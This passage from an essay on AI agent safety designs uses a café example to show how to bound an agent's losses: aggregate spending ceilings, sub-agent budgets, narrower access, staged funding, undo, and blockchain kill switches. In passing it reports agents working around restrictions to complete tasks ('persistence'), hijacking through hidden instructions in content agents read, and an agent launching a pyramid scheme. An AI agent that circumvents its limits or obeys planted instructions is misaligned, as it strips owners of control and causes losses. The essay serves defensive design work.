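The pyramid scheme satisfies the instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, trace such failures to the difference between the goal a designer specifies and what people value. They compare a badly specified goal to what economists call an incomplete contract, which does not specify the intended behaviour in every situation. They write that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete.

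The café's instruction mentions supplies and margins but omits the taste of the coffee, the cleanliness of the kitchen and everything else the owner takes for granted. Suppose the agent is considering three changes:

| Change | Effect on measured profit | Later cost that the instruction omits |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a lower price for milk | +$60 | None |
| Buy beans that are close to expiry | +$180 | $900, as regulars stop coming |
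| Cut the cleaner's hours | +$120 | $600, after a failed inspection |

An agent that optimizes only for the measured figure makes all three. It reports a gain of $360, but the café ends up $1,140 worse off.

More generally, let *m*(*x*) be the measured benefit of a plan *x* and *h*(*x*) the harm that the instruction omits. The agent chooses the plan with the highest *m*(*x*), while the owner gets *m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*). Because *h* plays no part in the choice, the agent would accept any amount of harm for one more dollar of measured benefit. It will also tend to favor harmful plans, because fresh beans and clean floors cost money and sacrificing them is one of the easiest ways to raise *m*.

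The owner could add rules about fresh beans and cleaning, but each rule covers only a problem that somebody has thought of. Stricter enforcement doesn't help with problems nobody has anticipated because, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, enforcing an agreement's clauses cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

An employer can give a new barista incomplete instructions because the barista already knows not to serve stale coffee, and because law and custom fill many of the remaining gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could use this kind of shared knowledge, law and custom to interpret an incomplete contract, as people do.

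Language models have since made part of that proposal look more achievable. A current model can explain why stale beans would be a bad way to save money, and an agent built on it would probably not buy them on an ordinary day. This is a good reason to expect fewer absurd results than from a simple maximiser. But an agent that can describe what people want won't necessarily act on it. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task. A hijacked agent may also act against wishes that its model can describe correctly.

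A result that nobody can specify is also hard to price. If the café's margin rises by two points, the agent may have bargained well, or the wholesale price of milk may have fallen. An escrow judge would have trouble telling which, so the owner couldn't safely make the agent's fee depend on the result. The owner also can't set a sensible stake for harm that nobody has thought of.

### Small limits that add up

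Even payments can exceed what the principal meant to risk, because small limits add up over time and across agents. A stake of $600 a month becomes $7,200 a year if the owner keeps renewing it without noticing the waste. The owner could easily miss it in an open-ended task, since the regulars may take all winter to stop coming.

Sub-agents can multiply a limit faster. Suppose the café's agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If every new agent gets a copy of the $600 limit, together they can spend $24,000, which is more than the café has. If each sub-agent's share comes out of its parent's budget instead, the total stays at $600 however many agents there are.

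A large company faces the same problem from the start. Suppose a catering company runs 1,000 agents, each with $50 a month, and each has a 1% chance of wasting its whole budget. How those failures are related makes a great difference to the likely losses and none to the worst case:

| | Agents fail independently | One fault makes all of them fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a month | $500 | $500 |
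| Chance of losing more than $1,000 | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing everything | practically zero | 1% |
| Worst-case loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Such a shared fault could come from a bad model update, as with the 100 insured cafés, or from hidden instructions in a catalogue that all 1,000 agents read.

The company therefore has to derive its limits from the total it can afford. If *n* agents can each spend *ℓ* per period, and *k* periods may pass before somebody stops them, the most they can spend is

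*n* × *k* × *ℓ*.

To keep this within a stake of *S*, each agent's limit must be at most *S* / (*nk*). With 1,000 agents, a stake of $5,000 and a fault that might go unnoticed for one month, that is $5 each. If the fault might go unnoticed for three months, the limit falls to $1.67, which would make most of the agents useless.

A better arrangement keeps the $50 limits and adds a $5,000 ceiling on all the agents' spending together, enforced by one ledger that reserves money before each payment. The ledger must not reset this total until a person has checked the results. Any agent can still spend $50, but the company can never lose more than $5,000 in payments between checks. However, the agents now depend on one another. If a fault makes 100 of them waste their full budgets, the ledger will also block payments by the other 900, including those that are working properly.

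The company could also limit how much all its agents together pay any new supplier. If they all tried to send $50 to the same fraudulent site, a $500 limit would stop them after ten payments. But an attacker with many sites could get around this limit, so it can only supplement the overall ceiling.

The same ledger can also count emails to customers or deleted records. A thousand agents that each send one rude email will damage a company's reputation far more than one such agent would. A ceiling of 50 emails a day limits the number of messages but not the damage the worst one will do.

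### Narrower access and smaller steps

The most direct way to limit losses that don't involve a payment is to give the agent less access. The café's agent can work out which drinks sell best from daily totals, and if it never receives customers' names, it can't disclose them. The owner could let it draft emails but not send them, or give it its own address so that suppliers don't mistake its messages for the owner's.

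These restrictions bound the fourth term of loss better than any payment limit does, as long as they hold, but they also make the agent less useful. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, an agent that can only make suggestions leaves the work to its user. Without customers' names, the café's agent can't write to the regulars who have stopped coming.

The two incidents show that restrictions have to cover what the agent can do to the outside world as well as its access to the principal's own property. OpenAI did not control access to Medicare's data, and the Philadelphia tip form was open to anyone. A browser that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip, but it would also stop the café's agent from ordering through any supplier's website. A list of approved sites is less restrictive, but it would prevent the agent from finding a supplier the owner hasn't heard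 of, and finding one may be the best way to improve the margins.

The owner could also split the open-ended task into transactions that existing mechanisms can bound. For example, the owner might ask the agent to get milk quotes from three dairies, then approve an order of up to $150, then request a draft of a new menu. Each payment would have a spending limit, and a program could check each order's quantity and price. This gives good control over payments and often over the value received.

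If an agent divides its own task into steps, it can choose steps that look harmless separately. Reading the customer list may be acceptable, and so may emailing a supplier, but the two together can disclose the list. Ten price rises of 2% might each pass a check that rejects anything above 3%, though together they raise the price by about 22%. The checks therefore have to cover combined effects, and the owner has to know which combinations matter. If the owner divides the task instead, the agent loses the chance to notice an option that spans several steps, such as buying milk and cakes from the same bakery.

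With staged funding, the owner could divide the $600 into six stages of $100 and release each one only after checking how the previous one was spent. If the checks are accurate, the agent can waste at most $100 before the owner notices and stops the funding. But if each check takes 20 minutes, the owner spends two hours a month on them, and avoiding such work was the reason for having an agent. An agent could also behave well for five stages and waste the sixth, though the loss would still be only $100.

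Releasing money in stages does little to limit harm that appears late or costs nothing to cause. The beans that drive away regulars would pass all six checks if the customers didn't leave until spring. Withholding the next $100 also wouldn't stop the agent from sending a harmful email.

### Actions that somebody can undo

A principal can let an agent act and then reverse its mistakes, instead of restricting it beforehand. *GoEX* (2024), a proposal by Shishir Patil and colleagues for software that runs agents' actions, argues that it is often easier for people to judge an action after seeing its result than to approve it in advance. The design therefore combines an undo feature with limits on the damage an action can do.

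Later work has tested the idea on real tools. *STRATUS* (2025) applies it to agents that repair faults in cloud services. If an agent's changes leave the service in a worse state, the system reverses them and the agent tries again. On two benchmarks, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. That comparison covers the whole system, so the improvement can't all be attributed to undo, but the result suggests that the ability to undo mistakes need not make agents less useful. It may let them attempt repairs that would otherwise be too risky.

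Cloud services suit this approach because software controls almost everything involved. Parts of the café's task are similar. Suppose the agent changes the online price of a $4 coffee to $0.40, and a program restores the old price after an hour. The café loses $3.60 on each coffee ordered in that hour. If the website accepts orders for at most 30 coffees an hour, the loss is at most $108. Undoing an action limits the loss only if something limits both how fast the harm grows and how long it takes to reverse.

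In both cases, a 24-hour period for undoing mistakes would have ended long before anyone knew there was something to undo. Almost two months passed before OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach, and the police learned of the false tip only after 81 days.

Some actions also can't really be undone. Deleting a sent email from the café's outbox doesn't make the supplier forget it, and correcting the menu doesn't help a customer who has already eaten the cake with nuts. The best substitute for undoing them is a delay. Software could hold outgoing emails for half an hour so that the owner can stop a bad one, but this works only if the owner checks them, and it would slow the agent's negotiations.

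Reversible payments have a different drawback, because they move the risk to the seller. If the café could take back its payment to the dairy within 24 hours, the café would be safer, but a cautious dairy would wait a day before sending the milk.

### Limits that nobody can stop

Many of the strongest payment limits rely on smart contracts, which are hard to combine with a way to undo payments. Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new ways for AI to do harm. One reason is that a mistaken blockchain payment can't be reversed, as a bank payment often can.

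A harmful contract is worse than a harmful payment because it can keep running. The agent's pyramid scheme could continue to attract victims after the principal switched off the agent. Investigators might struggle to trace the scheme because its wallet address need not reveal who was behind it. Marino and Juels also worry that automatic payment would help a harmful agent recruit people, since recruits wouldn't have to trust the agent to pay them.

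The paper illustrates its argument with scenarios and doesn't measure how often such things happen. It also gives reasons to think the danger has limits. Companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money can identify customers and stop suspicious transfers, and the issuers of some tokens, including USDC, can freeze them. Developers can build an emergency exit into a contract, and Ethereum's users have rolled back the blockchain at least once. But an agent might learn to avoid companies that make these checks, and an emergency exit has to be in place before anything goes wrong.

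The objection applies much more strongly to contracts that act than to those that only refuse. A spending limit on a blockchain can reject a payment, but it can't send one by itself. If the limit is too low, the money stays in the café's account and the owner can register a new mandate. A rejected payment can still do damage, for instance if the milk doesn't arrive, but it doesn't create a scheme that nobody can shut down. Marino and Juels themselves list spending limits among the safeguards they want researchers to develop, along with reversible transactions and kill switches, which would let somebody stop a contract that an agent has created.

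Ciliberto and colleagues argue for enforcement, starting from the fact that compensation can't undo every harm. They also point out that the result to avoid is often easier to state than the actions that might cause it. A car crash is easy to define, but it is much harder to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to one. Similarly, the café's owner can require that no customer's address leaves the café's systems, even though nobody could list every message that would break that rule. Part of an open-ended task can therefore have a strict limit, provided that software can observe and control every route to the forbidden result.

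The remaining difficulty is deciding who may stop a contract. If the café's owner could halt an escrow at any time and withdraw the money, the printer would have no reason to start work. A narrower switch could block new orders while existing ones went on to payment or refund as agreed. The café's agent must not control the switch, because a hijacked agent could use it to block milk orders. A thief with the owner's key could also block orders, but couldn't use the switch to steal money if it can't release funds or raise a limit.
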